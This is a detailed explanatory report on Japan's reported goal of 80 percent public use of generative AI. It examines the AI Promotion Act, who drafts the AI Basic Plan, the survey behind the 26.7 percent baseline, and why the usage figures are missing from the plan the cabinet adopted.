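# Japan's goal of having 80 percent of its population use AI

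## Japan's AI law and the bodies that write the plan

Japan's goal of having 80 percent of its population use AI became public in early December 2025, when news agencies reported on a draft government plan. Kyodo News reported in *Japan aims to raise usage of AI to 80%* (2025) that the government wanted to raise the share of individuals who use generative AI from 26.7 percent in fiscal 2024 to 50 percent and eventually to 80 percent. Generative AI, such as a chatbot, produces text, images, sound or code on request. The government also wanted 1 trillion yen (about $6.4 billion) in private investment.

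The cabinet of Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi adopted the plan on 23 December 2025. The goals are often wrongly dated January 2026, but only the English version came out that month. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune links to a provisional translation with a file date of 16 January 2026. That translation, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), contains neither the usage goals nor the investment figure. A second plan replaced the first in July 2026.

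### The economic problems behind it

In its first plan, the government presents AI as a way to deal with population decline, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), a set of slides on the current state of AI policy, gives thirty-year figures for all three. The working-age population outside Tokyo has shrunk by about a fifth, or some 15 million people. Companies' domestic capital investment has stayed between 80 and 90 trillion yen. Real wages per person have risen by about 3 percent, while American wages rose by about 50 percent.

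The Cabinet Office pairs each problem with a forecast of what AI could do about it. Mizuho Research & Technologies, a think tank, estimated that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working hours by an average of 17.2 percent, equivalent to about 12 million workers. The market researcher IDC Japan expected data centre investment to triple from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029. The Cabinet Office expects productivity growth of 1.3 percent a year to help raise real wages by about 1 percent a year.

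These forecasts are weak support for a goal about how many people use generative AI. An extra 0.8 trillion yen of data centres is about 1 percent of what companies already invest. The saving in working hours depends partly on robots and driverless vehicles, and the 80 percent includes people whose use of AI doesn't reduce working hours, such as someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe.

### Why Japan passed the AI Promotion Act

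The plan's legal basis is Act No. 53 of 2025, on promoting the research, development and use of AI. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on 28 May 2025. Official translators shorten the name to "AI Act", but "AI Promotion Act" avoids confusion with the European Union's law. In a one-page summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, the government said that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many citizens were worried about it. The law is therefore meant to both promote innovation and reduce risks.

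In July 2025, Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister for science and technology policy, listed AI's benefits and risks on a single slide in *日本の最新の科学技術政策* (2025). The benefits included relief from labour shortages, less clerical work and earlier detection of disease. The risks included more sophisticated crime, leaks of confidential information, disinformation, copyright infringement and effects on jobs and schooling.

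Until then Japan had relied on voluntary guidance. *日本の AI 法制* (2026), by One Asia Lawyers, traces the change to a Cabinet Office study group, whose interim report of 4 February 2025 recommended giving the government's guidelines and fact-finding a basis in statute. Other governments were moving in opposite directions. The EU had passed a law with extensive duties and fines in 2024, and the United States had withdrawn its 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025.

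But the outline of the law was older than the interim report. By November 2024, Cabinet Office officials had prepared a briefing on the bill for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks the government's bills. The bill, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2024), already combined principles and measures with a strategy and a headquarters to put them into practice. Officials had not yet settled the names of the strategy and the headquarters, and left circles in their place.

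Most of the Act took effect on 4 June 2025, the day it was promulgated. It came into full effect on 1 September, when the chapters on the plan and the headquarters took effect. JST reported in *AI Strategic Headquarters launched with Minoru Kiuchi in charge* (2025) that Kiuchi became the first minister responsible.

### What the Act contains

The Act has only 28 articles, and Japanese Law Translation has published the full text in English as *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). The Act defines AI by function, as technology that stands in for human cognition, inference and judgement, along with the systems that process inputs and return results. This definition covers far more than generative AI.

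Article 3 sets out the law's basic principles. Japan is to keep the ability to develop AI at home and make its AI industries more competitive, partly for national security. Policy is to cover every stage from basic research to use in daily life, because the stages depend on one another. Since misuse could lead to crime, leaks of personal information or copyright infringement, the government must take measures such as ensuring transparency. Japan is also to seek a leading role in international cooperation.

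The law gives the state the heaviest duties and citizens the lightest. Article 4 makes the national government responsible for drawing up and carrying out AI policy and requires it to promote AI in its own offices. Local governments are responsible for measures suited to their areas. Universities and research institutes are to "endeavor" to do research, spread the results and train people, and the state must respect researchers' independence.

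One Asia Lawyers point out that Article 7 is in practice the only article aimed at companies. It says businesses should endeavor to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and must cooperate with national and local government measures. The article applies to firms that develop or sell AI products and to firms whose staff only use generative AI at work. In a Diet answer in April 2025, the minister in charge took the view that it also covers foreign companies doing business with people in Japan.

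Under Article 8, citizens, the last group listed, are to try to deepen their "understanding and interest" in AI and to cooperate with official measures. The article does not require them to use AI, or even to try it. The government wants 80 percent of the population to use AI, and toward that goal the Act offers mainly education and public relations, which Article 15 lists among the state's tasks.

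Two articles deal with harm. Article 13 requires the state to draw up guidelines in line with international norms. The ministers approved these non-binding guidelines on 19 December 2025. (Kyodo's English report used "guidelines" for the draft plan, which is a separate document.) Article 16 requires the state to collect information on AI, analyse cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights, and work out countermeasures. The state then gives companies and others guidance or advice based on its findings. One Asia Lawyers note that the Japanese wording makes this follow-up a task of the state rather than optional.

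The Act contains no penalties, so a company that ignores Article 7 faces no fine under it, although criminal law, copyright law and personal information law still apply to what the company does with AI. One Asia Lawyers warns companies not to infer too much from the lack of penalties, citing press reports that officials have considered publishing the names of firms in some Article 16 cases. The government must also review the Act in light of international trends and social change. Committees in both houses of the Diet passed resolutions calling on it to consider risk-based regulation if dangers emerge that existing rules cannot handle. The committees also wanted investigators to avoid imposing excessive burdens and disclosure on companies.

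The firm concludes from this that the Act is partly a first step toward stricter rules. That may prove right, but the review clause provides for whatever measures the government finds necessary, which could either loosen or tighten the law.

Japanese lawyers call this type of statute a "basic law". The land ministry explains in a note, *「基本法」とは*, that a basic law states national policy for an important field, often comes with a special body to carry it out, and rarely affects citizens' rights and duties directly. The AI Promotion Act fits the ministry's definition except that its title lacks the words "basic law", which the definition requires.

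### Who writes the plan

Article 18 requires the government to have an AI basic plan. The plan must state the basic policy, the measures the government should take, and anything else needed to advance them. The article does not require a numerical target.

| Body | Who belongs to it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Strategic Headquarters | The prime minister as chair, the chief cabinet secretary and the AI strategy minister as deputies, and all other ministers | Prepares the draft plan, promotes it and follows up the results |
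| Council for the Promotion of AI Strategy | The AI strategy minister as chair, with senior officials from the ministries and agencies | Coordinates the ministries' work |
| Expert Panel on AI Strategy | 16 members from industry, universities and elsewhere | Gives opinions on the plan and its revisions |
| Cabinet Office secretariat | Officials of the office for science, technology and innovation | Handles the administration for the Headquarters and the council |

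The Headquarters drafts the plan and the prime minister submits it to the cabinet for a decision, after which it must be published without delay. Changes to the plan follow the same procedure. Every minister sits in both bodies, so the same people approve the text twice. The Headquarters approved the first plan on 19 December 2025 and the cabinet approved it on 23 December. They approved the second on 10 and 14 July 2026, respectively.

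According to the minutes of the AI Strategic Headquarters' first meeting (2025), held on 12 September, then prime minister Shigeru Ishiba instructed Kiuchi to start work on a plan with four pillars: using AI, creating AI, making AI more trustworthy and working alongside AI. Ishiba left office soon afterwards, but his pillars became the four basic policies of the first plan, and Takaichi's cabinet kept them in the second.

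Little of the drafting can have happened in these meetings. The first lasted twenty minutes. According to the Headquarters' minutes, ministers approved the draft plan and the guidelines unchanged in a ten-minute meeting on 19 December 2025, and met for another ten minutes on 10 July 2026 for the second plan. By then Kimi Onoda had succeeded Kiuchi as AI strategy minister.

Officials do the detailed work. The Headquarters' *人工知能戦略推進会議の開催について* (2025), the decision that created the council, lists members from agencies as varied as the National Police Agency, the defence ministry, the Imperial Household Agency and the casino regulator. Below the council is a working group of section chiefs, chaired by a Cabinet Office official. Officials from the same office briefed the government's legal examiners on the bill in 2024 and now handle administration for both the Headquarters and the council. This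 secretariat is probably the plan's main author.

The Headquarters can request documents, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. If it sees a particular need, it can also ask anyone else for help, including companies. The Act does not give it the power to order companies to do anything.

### What a cabinet decision binds

A cabinet decision commits the government. Under Japan's constitution, the cabinet answers to the Diet collectively, and officials have long taken this to mean that ministers must act as one. The Cabinet Secretariat's *「閣内不一致」（閣内不統一）に関する国会答弁について* collects their statements to the Diet. In 2001, a senior official of the Cabinet Legislation Bureau explained that politicians may voice personal opinions but follow the cabinet's policy when acting as ministers. According to *第５課 権力分立*, a teaching text from Japan's development agency,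 JICA, the prime minister then directs and supervises the ministries on the cabinet's behalf.

The AI basic plan assigns its measures to specific ministries. In the first plan, the Cabinet Office names the responsible ministries after each measure and marks the lead ministry with a double circle when several share the work. For example, the Digital Agency leads on generative AI in government offices, and the economy ministry handles subsidies that help smaller companies adopt AI.

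The plan cannot replace legislation, and it does not appropriate money. The government wanted easier rules on personal data for AI development, so it gave the Personal Information Protection Commission the task of aiming for an early amendment bill, which the Diet would still have to pass. Article 10 requires the state to take the necessary "financial measures", which gives a ministry grounds to include its assigned work in its budget request, but the Diet still votes on the budget.

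Kyodo described the draft plan as not legally binding, and the adopted plan also places no legal obligations on citizens or companies. It does not require people to use chatbots or companies to invest in data centres. The Act sets no penalty if the government misses its own goals. Under the first plan, the Headquarters is to set "appropriate benchmarks", monitor progress and revise the plan, in principle every year.

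## How the 26.7 percent starting figure was measured

The 26.7 percent in the news reports comes from an online survey of 1,030 people in Japan. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published the result on 8 July 2025 in its *2025 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan*. About 275 respondents said they were using generative AI or had used it in the past. They answered in January and February 2025, near the end of Japan's fiscal year 2024 (April 2024 to March 2025), so the figure was about ten months old when the draft plan reached the press.

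The communications ministry asked people in the United States, Germany and China the same questions, and news reports covered the comparison. *Japan lagging in generative AI use with 26.7% adoption in FY 2024* (2025), a Kyodo report that the Pakistani news agency APP carried on the day of publication, compared Japan with the United States, at 68.8 percent, and China, at 81.2 percent. In December, Kyodo News and Jiji Press' *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* compared Japan with the same two countries. Neither mentioned Germany, at 59.2 percent. According to Kyodo, the draft gave only a rounded starting point of "around 25 percent".

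| Country | Respondents | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1,030 | 9.1% | 26.7% | 17.6 points |
| Germany | 520 | 34.6% | 59.2% | 24.6 points |
| United States | 520 | 46.3% | 68.8% | 22.5 points |
| China | 520 | 56.3% | 81.2% | 24.9 points |

The share in Japan almost tripled in a year, but it rose by fewer percentage points than in any of the other three countries, so Japan fell further behind. The gap with the United States grew from 37 points to 42.

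### Who answered

The communications ministry hired a research firm, NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting, which passed part of the survey work to the polling company Macromill. They set equal quotas by age and sex. In Japan, 103 men and 103 women answered in each age group from the 20s to the 60s, and in the other countries, 52 men and 52 women did. The ministry left out people under 20 and those aged 70 or over.

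The results by age group in Japan were:

- 20s: 44.7 percent
- 30s: 23.8 percent
- 40s: 29.6 percent
- 50s: 19.9 percent
- 60s: 15.5 percent

The plain average of these five figures is 26.7 percent, so the ministry evidently did not weight the age groups by their real size. Japan has many more people in their 50s than in their 20s, but adjusting for that would only lower the result to about 26 percent. The dip among people in their 30s may not be real, since a six-point difference can easily occur by chance in groups of 206 people.

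The 1,030 respondents were not a random sample. They came from a survey company's panel of people who had signed up to answer questionnaires online. For a random sample of that size, chance alone would give a margin of error of about three points either way. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' previous white paper, *令和6年版 情報通信白書* (2024), warned that such panels have few registered members in some countries and age groups, which may skew the answers.

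An online panel also misses everyone who is offline. According to the communications ministry, 85.6 percent of people in Japan used the internet in 2024. If the rest had never used generative AI, and internet users in general had used it at the same rate as the panel, the 26.7 percent would fall to about 23 percent. That correction is probably too large for people aged 20 to 69, because many of those offline are older. It also doesn't account for a likely bias among internet users, since those who answer online surveys may be more at ease with new software than the others.

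Leaving out people over 70 probably raised the figure, since they are likely to use AI less than the people surveyed, and leaving out teenagers probably lowered it. The age limits seem to have been set for practical reasons. *生成AI利用者この1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大* (2026), a Japanese article on the next survey, explains that the organisers left out people aged 70 or over and children under 15 to be sure of getting enough respondents.

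The communications ministry's yearly survey of internet and telephone use would be a sounder basis for a goal about the whole public, because it draws households at random from the resident register, accepts replies by post and has no upper age limit. In 2025 the ministry sent questionnaires to 40,592 households in 220 places and received 17,916 usable replies, a response rate of 45.5 percent. One weakness is that people in their 20s head only 515 of those households, while people aged 60 or over head 10,148.

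### What counted as using AI

NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting asked people whether they had ever used generative AI services "in work or daily life". Models that people had downloaded to their own computers counted too.

Respondents gave a separate answer for each type of service, and the ministry counted everyone who had used at least one as a user. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026) published the figures by type a year later. Text services such as ChatGPT accounted for most of the total, at 24.0 percent of respondents. Fewer had used services for images and video (7.5 percent), program code (5.3 percent), speech (4.2 percent) or music (3.1 percent).

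In the Japanese edition of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' 2025 white paper, *令和7年版 情報通信白書* (2025), respondents counted as users if they chose 使っている（過去使ったことがある）, "using (have used in the past)". The 26.7 percent therefore includes both people who use generative AI all day and people who tried it once and never used it again. Jiji correctly reported the figure as the share of people who "have used" generative AI. Kyodo wrote in December that 26.7 percent "used" it in fiscal 2024, which sounds like use during that year.

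The 26.7 percent figure may also miss some AI use. NTT Data Institute asked separately about products with AI built in, so someone who reads AI-written summaries in a search engine but has never opened a chatbot could have answered no to the question used for this figure.

The previous year's 9.1 percent is not exactly comparable because it came from a different study, in which the communications ministry asked about generative AI as one of several technologies, along with the metaverse, digital tokens and self-driving cars. The oldest group in that study was "60 and over". Asking about each type of service in 2025 may have reminded some people of services they had tried. But the change in questions can't explain most of the rise, because use of text services alone reached 24.0 percent.

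### How good the international comparison is

Every country's sample had the same age limits and the same share of people in each age group, so Japan's older population does not explain its low result. The gaps between Japan and the other countries are also too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error with 520 respondents would be about four points and Japan was 32 points behind Germany, the next-lowest country.

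The survey's main weakness is that the people who join a panel may not be representative of their country. NTT Data Institute set quotas for age and sex, but these don't balance income, education or city living. It published respondents' household income only for Japan, so readers can't check whether the Chinese or American respondents were richer than average. If the Chinese panel consists mainly of well-off people in big cities, the 81.2 percent figure is a poor guide to AI use in the rest of China.

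Another result from the same survey gives some reason to doubt its comparison between countries. NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting also asked about entertainment in virtual worlds, such as concerts that people attend as avatars. In Japan 8.6 percent had tried it, compared with 31 to 45.6 percent in the other three countries. It is hard to believe that so many adults under 70 in those countries had been to a virtual event by early 2025. Either people there are far keener on digital novelties than the Japanese, or the panels abroad contain an unusual number of enthusiasts, or both. An excess of enthusiasts abroad would make Japan's gap in AI use look wider than it is.

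The choice of countries also matters, because the United States and China lead the world in developing AI and almost any country would look slow beside them. South Korea, a neighbour with a reputation for adopting technology quickly, is a useful comparison. DigitalToday reporter Seulgi Son (2025) wrote that a survey by South Korea's broadcasting regulator and a state research institute found that 24.0 percent of people had used generative AI in 2024 and 38.9 percent in 2025. Those figures are much closer to Japan's 26.7 percent than to the American 68.8 percent. The Korean survey used its own panel and questions, so it can't show which country was ahead, but it suggests that differences in method could explain a good part of the gaps in the ministry's table.

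Japan was probably behind the United States, Germany and China in AI use in early 2025, but how far behind is much less certain. The 81.2 percent figure for China, which Japan would have to reach to catch up, may not describe that country accurately.

### Why most people had not used it

The ministry asked people who had never used a text service for their reasons, and they could choose more than one. In the fiscal 2024 survey, the communications ministry found these to be the most common:

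| Reason | Share of non-users |
|---|---|
| Not necessary for my life or work | 40.4% |
| I don't know how to use it | 38.6% |
| No attractive services | 18.3% |
| No suitable equipment or setup | 8.9% |
| Cost | 3.8% |
| Worries about leaks, security and safety | 3.8% |
| Worries about quality | 3.7% |

Few non-users gave the risks of AI as their reason for not using it, which is surprising, since the government justified the AI Promotion Act partly by citizens' worries about AI. In the same survey, 64 percent of all respondents saw a risk that information they typed into an AI service would leak to third parties, and slightly more saw a risk of criminals using AI. Non-users may have rarely cited these risks because people who see no use for a chatbot don't consider whether it is safe.

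These answers suggest that teaching people how to use AI would do more for the 80 percent goal than better safeguards. Safeguards may be worth having for other reasons, but they would win over few new users. The communications ministry asked non-users for their reasons again a year later and published the answers for all four countries. In Japan 38.8 percent said they did not know how to use AI, about twice the share in the United States (18.5 percent) and Germany (16.5 percent). The share who saw no need was slightly lower in Japan than in those two countries. The share of Japanese non-users who cited security worries had risen to 10.4 percent, still well below the share who did not know how to use AI.

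Lessons won't help with people who have no need for AI. In the fiscal 2024 survey, people were also asked what they would be willing to use AI for in their private lives, and the most popular answer was looking things up. 12.8 percent already used AI for this, 28.0 percent definitely wanted to, and 35.0 percent would consider it under some conditions. These groups total about 76 percent, slightly less than the goal. The other 24 percent were reluctant or did not want to. People change their minds, and some of the reluctant might still use AI for translation or at work. But to reach 80 percent, the government would have to persuade almost everyone who was open to using AI and some who were not.

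### Trying AI and using it regularly

The 12.8 percent is also weak evidence of how much smaller regular use was than the headline figure. It is weak because the question left out work and included older kinds of AI, and some people may have used AI only for other purposes. No other purpose on the list exceeded 10.0 percent.

In its next survey, in early 2026, the communications ministry asked people how often they used generative AI. In Japan, 58.8 percent said they had used it. Of those users, 30 percent used it almost every day, another 35 percent at least once a week, about 20 percent at least once a month, and 10 percent at least once a year. The remaining 5 percent had not used it in the past year, but the ministry still counted them as users.

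If the users of early 2025 had the same habits, about 17 percent of the people surveyed were using generative AI every week, compared with the 26.7 percent who had tried it. With these habits, if 80 percent of the population had tried AI, about 52 percent would use it weekly. The real figure could be lower, since the last people to try a technology are often the least interested in it.

Another drawback of using an "ever used" measure as a target is that it hardly ever goes down. A person who tries a chatbot once is counted permanently, even if they find it useless. The government could reach 80 percent while regular use was falling.

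### How many people 80 percent would be

Japan has about 123 million people, and about 29 percent of them are 65 or older. If the goals apply to the whole population, 26.7 percent is about 33 million people, 50 percent is 62 million and 80 percent is 98 million.

People under 65 make up 71 percent of Japan's population. Even if all of them used AI, the government would still need another nine points to reach 80 percent, or about 11 million people aged 65 or over, just under a third of that age group. This calculation counts babies and other children under 15, who are about 11 percent of the population, as users. If none of them counted, roughly seven in ten people aged 65 or over would have to use AI, even if everyone from 15 to 64 did.

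Japan was far from either figure in early 2025. Only 15.5 percent of people in their 60s had ever tried generative AI. The survey left out people in their 70s, but the communications ministry found that just 53.0 percent of them used a smartphone to go online in 2024.

The goal would require fewer AI users if it covered only the ages in the survey. About 16 percent of Japan's people are under 20 and about 23 percent are 70 or older, which leaves about 75 million people aged 20 to 69.

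| Usage rate | Whole population (about 123 million) | Ages 20 to 69 (about 75 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 26.7% | 33 million | 20 million |
| 50% | 62 million | 38 million |
| 80% | 98 million | 60 million |

If the goal covered only the narrower age range, the government would need 60 million users, slightly less than half of the whole population. The starting number of users would also be smaller. The estimate that 33 million people in Japan had used generative AI by early 2025 depends on assuming that small children and people in their 80s had tried it as often as everyone else.

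Kyodo wrote of "individual usage" and Jiji of the rate "among the public", but neither gave an age range, so it is unclear whether the goal is 60 million people or 98 million. If the government measures progress with the communications ministry's survey, the rate could reach 80 percent without anyone in their 60s having tried AI, as long as everyone from 20 to 59 had, because each of the five age groups counts for 20 percent of the result. That became easier in the next survey, which added people aged 15 to 19 as a sixth group of equal size, so respondents under 60 now make up 83 percent of the total.

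## The draft of December 2025 and the plan the cabinet adopted

The public knows of the goals of 50 percent, 80 percent and 1 trillion yen only from press reports about a draft of early December 2025. Between September and December the government published a rough outline, a fuller outline, a draft and the text that the cabinet adopted, but none of them contains the three figures. The first plan therefore does not settle whether 80 percent means 60 million people or 98 million.

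### The outlines of September and November

When Ishiba told Kiuchi to start work on a plan at the first meeting of the AI Strategic Headquarters on 12 September 2025, the ministers' papers already included an 11-page rough outline written by officials. A news report on the outline, Asia News Network's *Japanese government’s AI Basic Plan to promote use of AI* (2025), put the previous year's usage rate at around 20 percent for individuals and 50 percent for companies. The outline itself had no usage rates. Officials wrote only that Japan had not made enough use of AI and invested little in it for the size of its economy. They wanted to spread an attitude of "try it first" (まず使ってみる) through society.

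In November, officials presented a fuller outline to ministers. They had added the ministries responsible for each measure and now wanted "almost all citizens", of every generation, to adopt the "try it first" attitude.

The public could comment on this outline from 21 to 27 November. Japan's newspaper association called this period extremely short for such an important plan and doubted that the government intended to respect the public's views. It also said the basic policies had too much about using and developing AI and too little about its risks, and it wanted them to include the protection of intellectual property.

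The government received 603 comments on the plan and 352 on the separate guidelines. Those on the plan were mainly about how to combine innovation with protection against risks. By 19 December, officials had added copyright to the plan's list of risks and promised an advice service for people whose rights generative AI infringes. The four basic policies still do not mention intellectual property.

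### The expert panel's argument over targets

The Expert Panel on AI Strategy first met on 19 September. At its second meeting, on 4 November, members disagreed about whether the plan should contain numerical targets.

According to the minutes, Masaya Mori, chief AI officer of the advertising group Hakuhodo DY, favoured concrete targets and thought that setting them for every generation would be effective. He also discussed what it would take to get 100 percent of government employees using AI. Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC supported concrete targets too. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor, wanted targets for AI safety as well as AI use, measured against the budgets and staff of foreign safety institutes.

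Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher, feared that a simple target for AI use would make use an end in itself, and that organisations would adopt AI just for appearances. She preferred a target for the number of published examples of how people use AI, because examples help others get started. Such a count might be useful to an office manager, but it would not measure how many people use AI.

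Okada, a lawyer on the panel from the firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, saw some value in targets but worried that officials would concentrate resources on whatever had a numerical target and neglect the rest. He also warned that figures could quickly go out of date in such a fast-moving field. This happened with the first goal of 50 percent, since the usage rate was already 58.8 percent in early 2026, soon after the cabinet adopted the plan.

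Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer at Nishimura & Asahi, wanted key performance indicators (KPIs), which measure how well a policy is working, instead of targets. If the government misses a KPI, it can change the policy or the measure, whereas a missed target tends to start an argument about blame. For AI use, he suggested measuring how often people use it, how long their sessions last and how many hours of training they receive. Shinichi Yamaguchi, an academic who studies online communication, also thought a usage rate alone was not enough. He wanted to know how actively people use AI and how large the gaps between groups are.

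Their suggestions would have separated regular users from people who had tried a chatbot once, but they would have cost more because somebody would have had to collect the data.

Fukuoka also asked for the plan to include an amount and a period for AI investment, which he thought would make it more credible. The outline did not include a sum.

At the end of the meeting, Tetsuro Fukunaga, a senior Cabinet Office official, promised to aim for a balanced set of numerical targets, using other countries' KPIs as a reference. So in early November, the officials writing the plan intended to set numerical targets.

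Members could get some of the text changed. Yuko Harayama, who heads a Tokyo centre that supports international AI projects, asked for a mention of dependence on AI and other psychological risks, and the outline released for comment lists "excessive dependence". She and Ema also disliked the word 反転攻勢, roughly "counteroffensive", for Japan's effort to catch up. Ema thought foreigners might misunderstand it. The Japanese text kept the word, and the English version uses "strategic offensive".

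### What the news agencies reported

Four weeks after that meeting, on 2 December, Kyodo News reported on a full draft of the plan. A blog post with an English translation of Kyodo's Japanese story, thinknablog's *国民の生成AI利用、将来8割 政府の初基本計画案、全容判明* (2025), adds that the draft reflected discussions as of 1 December and that the government would keep revising it. The blog is a weak source for the 1 December date. It is more certain that the text could still change, because the government would hear from experts before the cabinet decision, according to Kyodo's own English report.

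Jiji Press obtained a draft on Friday 5 December and published its report the next day. The two agencies agree on the main points and differ in some details:

| | Kyodo | Jiji |
|---|---|---|
| What would rise | Individuals' use of generative AI | The public's rate of AI use |
| First goal | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Later goal | 80 percent, "eventually" | 80 percent, "eventually" |
| Deadline | None given | None given |
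| Private investment | 1 trillion yen, through AI infrastructure | About 1 trillion yen, for research and development |

Jiji wrote "AI" and Kyodo wrote "generative AI", but they probably meant the same thing, because Jiji compared the goals with the ministry's figures for generative AI.

The missing deadline matters more, because without a date nobody can show that the government has missed the goal or work out how fast use would have to grow. The government would meet the goal whether it reached 80 percent in 2028 or in 2045. The translated Kyodo story gives only "in the near term" for reaching 50 percent.

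*Japan Unveils Draft AI Plan* (2025), a post on the law blog LexBlog, mistakenly calls the private money a "1-trillion-yen fund". Both agencies described investment that the government hoped to attract from companies, and neither mentioned a fund.

### What the published texts contain instead

The Cabinet Office published its own draft at about the same time. It is closely related to whatever document the news agencies saw. Jiji quoted a description of AI as "an intellectual foundation and an execution platform", and Kyodo quoted one of AI as the core of "risk management investment". Both descriptions are in the published draft, but the three figures are not.

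They are also missing from the text that ministers approved on 19 December and from the Cabinet Office's English translation of the adopted plan.

| Version | Who should "try it first" | The three figures | Promise of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough outline, September | Society | No | No |
| Outline, November | Almost all citizens | No | No |
| Published draft, early December | Almost all citizens | No | No |
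| Text approved on 19 December | Almost all citizens | No | Yes |
| English translation, January 2026 | "All generations" | No | Yes |

The phrase "almost all citizens" is the closest match to the 80 percent goal in the published Japanese texts. It is more ambitious in one way, since "almost all" is more than 80 percent, and it would also suit the "ever used" question in the communications ministry's survey. But the government undertakes only to spread a willingness to try AI, which a person can have without ever using it, so no survey figure could prove that the government had failed.

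The text of 19 December has several additions to the published draft that resemble parts of the reported draft. The published draft's only measures for raising money from companies are tax breaks and joint investment with the state. In the later text, the government also promises to "actively" attract private investment, without naming a sum.

LexBlog reported that the draft called for all ministries, and eventually all government employees, to adopt AI. In the published draft, however, officials wrote about everyday use of AI by government employees but did not promise it to all of them. In the text of 19 December, they added that staff at ministry headquarters would soon be able to use generative AI and that senior managers should be the first to use it. They also wrote that all central government employees, including those in regional branches, should eventually notice an improvement in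 their work.

Officials left the 50 percent, 80 percent and 1 trillion yen figures out of the final text but included some of the aims behind them.

### Why the figures are missing

The most likely reason is that leading members of the expert panel wanted more time to choose them. The panel met again on 5 December, the day Jiji obtained its draft. According to the minutes, Fukuoka still thought the plan should include investment sums and specific indicators. But he argued that numbers without a sound basis would damage trust in the policy, so there was no need to force them in now, and the government should quickly start work on better ones.

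Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chairs the panel, took a similar view. He considered KPIs important and wanted a careful, unhurried discussion of which figures would work in practice. The panel then left the final wording of the plan to him. The text that ministers approved two weeks later included the promise of benchmarks.

Several others on the panel repeated the warning from November. Okada, the lawyer at Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, wanted the government to look at how far AI raises productivity and creates new value, not only at how many people or firms have adopted it. Akiko Murakami, director of Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), wanted it to track whether AI reduces people's workload.

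This explanation is incomplete. The published draft contains neither the figures nor the promise of benchmarks, so it looks like the text brought to the meeting, before Matsuo settled the final wording. If so, the figures were already missing from the main text before Fukuoka spoke against including them.

The 50 and 80 percent figures may have been in another paper. At the meeting, Naganuma welcomed numerical targets in the plan as a step forward and referred to "the KPIs that have been set" (設定されたＫＰＩ), though the published draft has none. Members also repeatedly raised the same subjects, including adoption rates, the number of AI specialists, private investment and the size of AISI. They were probably responding to a list of proposed benchmarks. The two figures would fit well on such a list, and reporters who obtained it along with the plan could reasonably have described both as the draft.

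The minutes do not include the papers members received, so this remains a guess. It may also be that the figures were in an internal version of the plan, that officials removed them in early December, and that Jiji had an older copy.

Neither explanation would mean that the government gave up the goals, since a ministry can work towards a figure that is not in a cabinet decision. But anyone who cites the 80 percent should attribute it to Kyodo's or Jiji's report of a draft, because the adopted plan does not include it.

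### What ministers promised on 19 December

The minutes of the Headquarters' ten-minute meeting on 19 December contain remarks from twelve ministers and a deputy minister, besides Takaichi. None of them mentioned 50 or 80 percent. Ryosei Akazawa, the economy minister, came closest when he said he hoped to help build the country with the highest share of AI use in the world, but he did not give a date. China's share was already 81.2 percent, so his hope was slightly more ambitious than the reported goal of 80 percent.

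Takaichi gave figures for other things. She wanted more than 100,000 government employees to have access to the state's own generative AI service from May 2026, and she wanted the AISI to have 200 staff. She also announced that the government would put more than 1 trillion yen into AI measures "for the time being".

That sum is public money, whereas the investment goal that Kyodo and Jiji reported is for private money. Takaichi hoped that companies would respond to the government's spending by investing too, but she did not say how much.

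Takaichi's last instruction was for Onoda, the AI strategy minister, to expand the plan by the summer of 2026 with a roadmap for public and private investment, including investment targets. The text in front of her had no such targets, and the deadline allowed roughly the extra time that Fukuoka and Matsuo had wanted. She did not ask for a target for the public's use of AI.

### The plan the cabinet adopted

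The cabinet adopted the plan four days later under the subtitle "'Japan Rebooted' through 'Trustworthy AI'". Its stated aim is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, or "the most AI-friendly country in the world" in the official translation.

The plan has four chapters. The first describes Japan's situation and the risks of AI, and the last covers follow-up and revision. In between, the government sets out three principles, four policies and a list of measures. The principles are:

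- **Innovation and risk:** the government will promote innovation and deal with its risks together.
- **Agility:** it will plan, act, check the results and adjust, because AI changes quickly.
- **Home and abroad:** it will treat domestic and foreign policy on AI as one task.

Each of the four policies has its own set of measures.

| Policy | Short name in the translation | Measures | An example |
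|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up the use of AI | "Adopt AI" | 15 | Bring AI into medical care, farming and shipbuilding |
| Strengthen AI development | "Create AI" | 17 | Collect more good Japanese-language data |
| Lead on AI governance | "Enhance AI Trustworthiness" | 12 | Study deepfakes and other misuse |
| Keep adapting society to AI | "Collaborate with AI" | 19 | Work out who is liable when AI causes an accident |

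The lists contain 63 measures in total, or 62 if a review of regulations that appears twice is counted once. None has a deadline or a numerical target. The plan's only numerical target is the government's commitment to roughly double AISI's staff, which appears in the text above the third list.

The measures are mostly for ministries, companies, researchers and workers, and offer little to a retired person who has never used a chatbot. Only one is meant to help every citizen. Under it, the education ministry and others will support everyone in improving their "AI literacy", starting with schools.

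The Cabinet Office's English translation followed in January 2026. It keeps "all generations" but leaves out "almost all citizens", so people who read the plan in English miss the passage that comes closest to the 80 percent goal. The translators also left worries about jobs and the economy out of the list of risks. They advise readers to check the Japanese original.

### The promise to set benchmarks

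The government promises in the plan's last chapter to set and monitor benchmarks, and officials repeated this promise in their one-page summary for ministers. The plan does not name any benchmarks, give a date for choosing them or require the Headquarters to publish the results.

The government could also fully meet its promise of a benchmark by tracking the usage rate every year and comparing it with the rate in other countries, without committing itself to 80 percent as a target.

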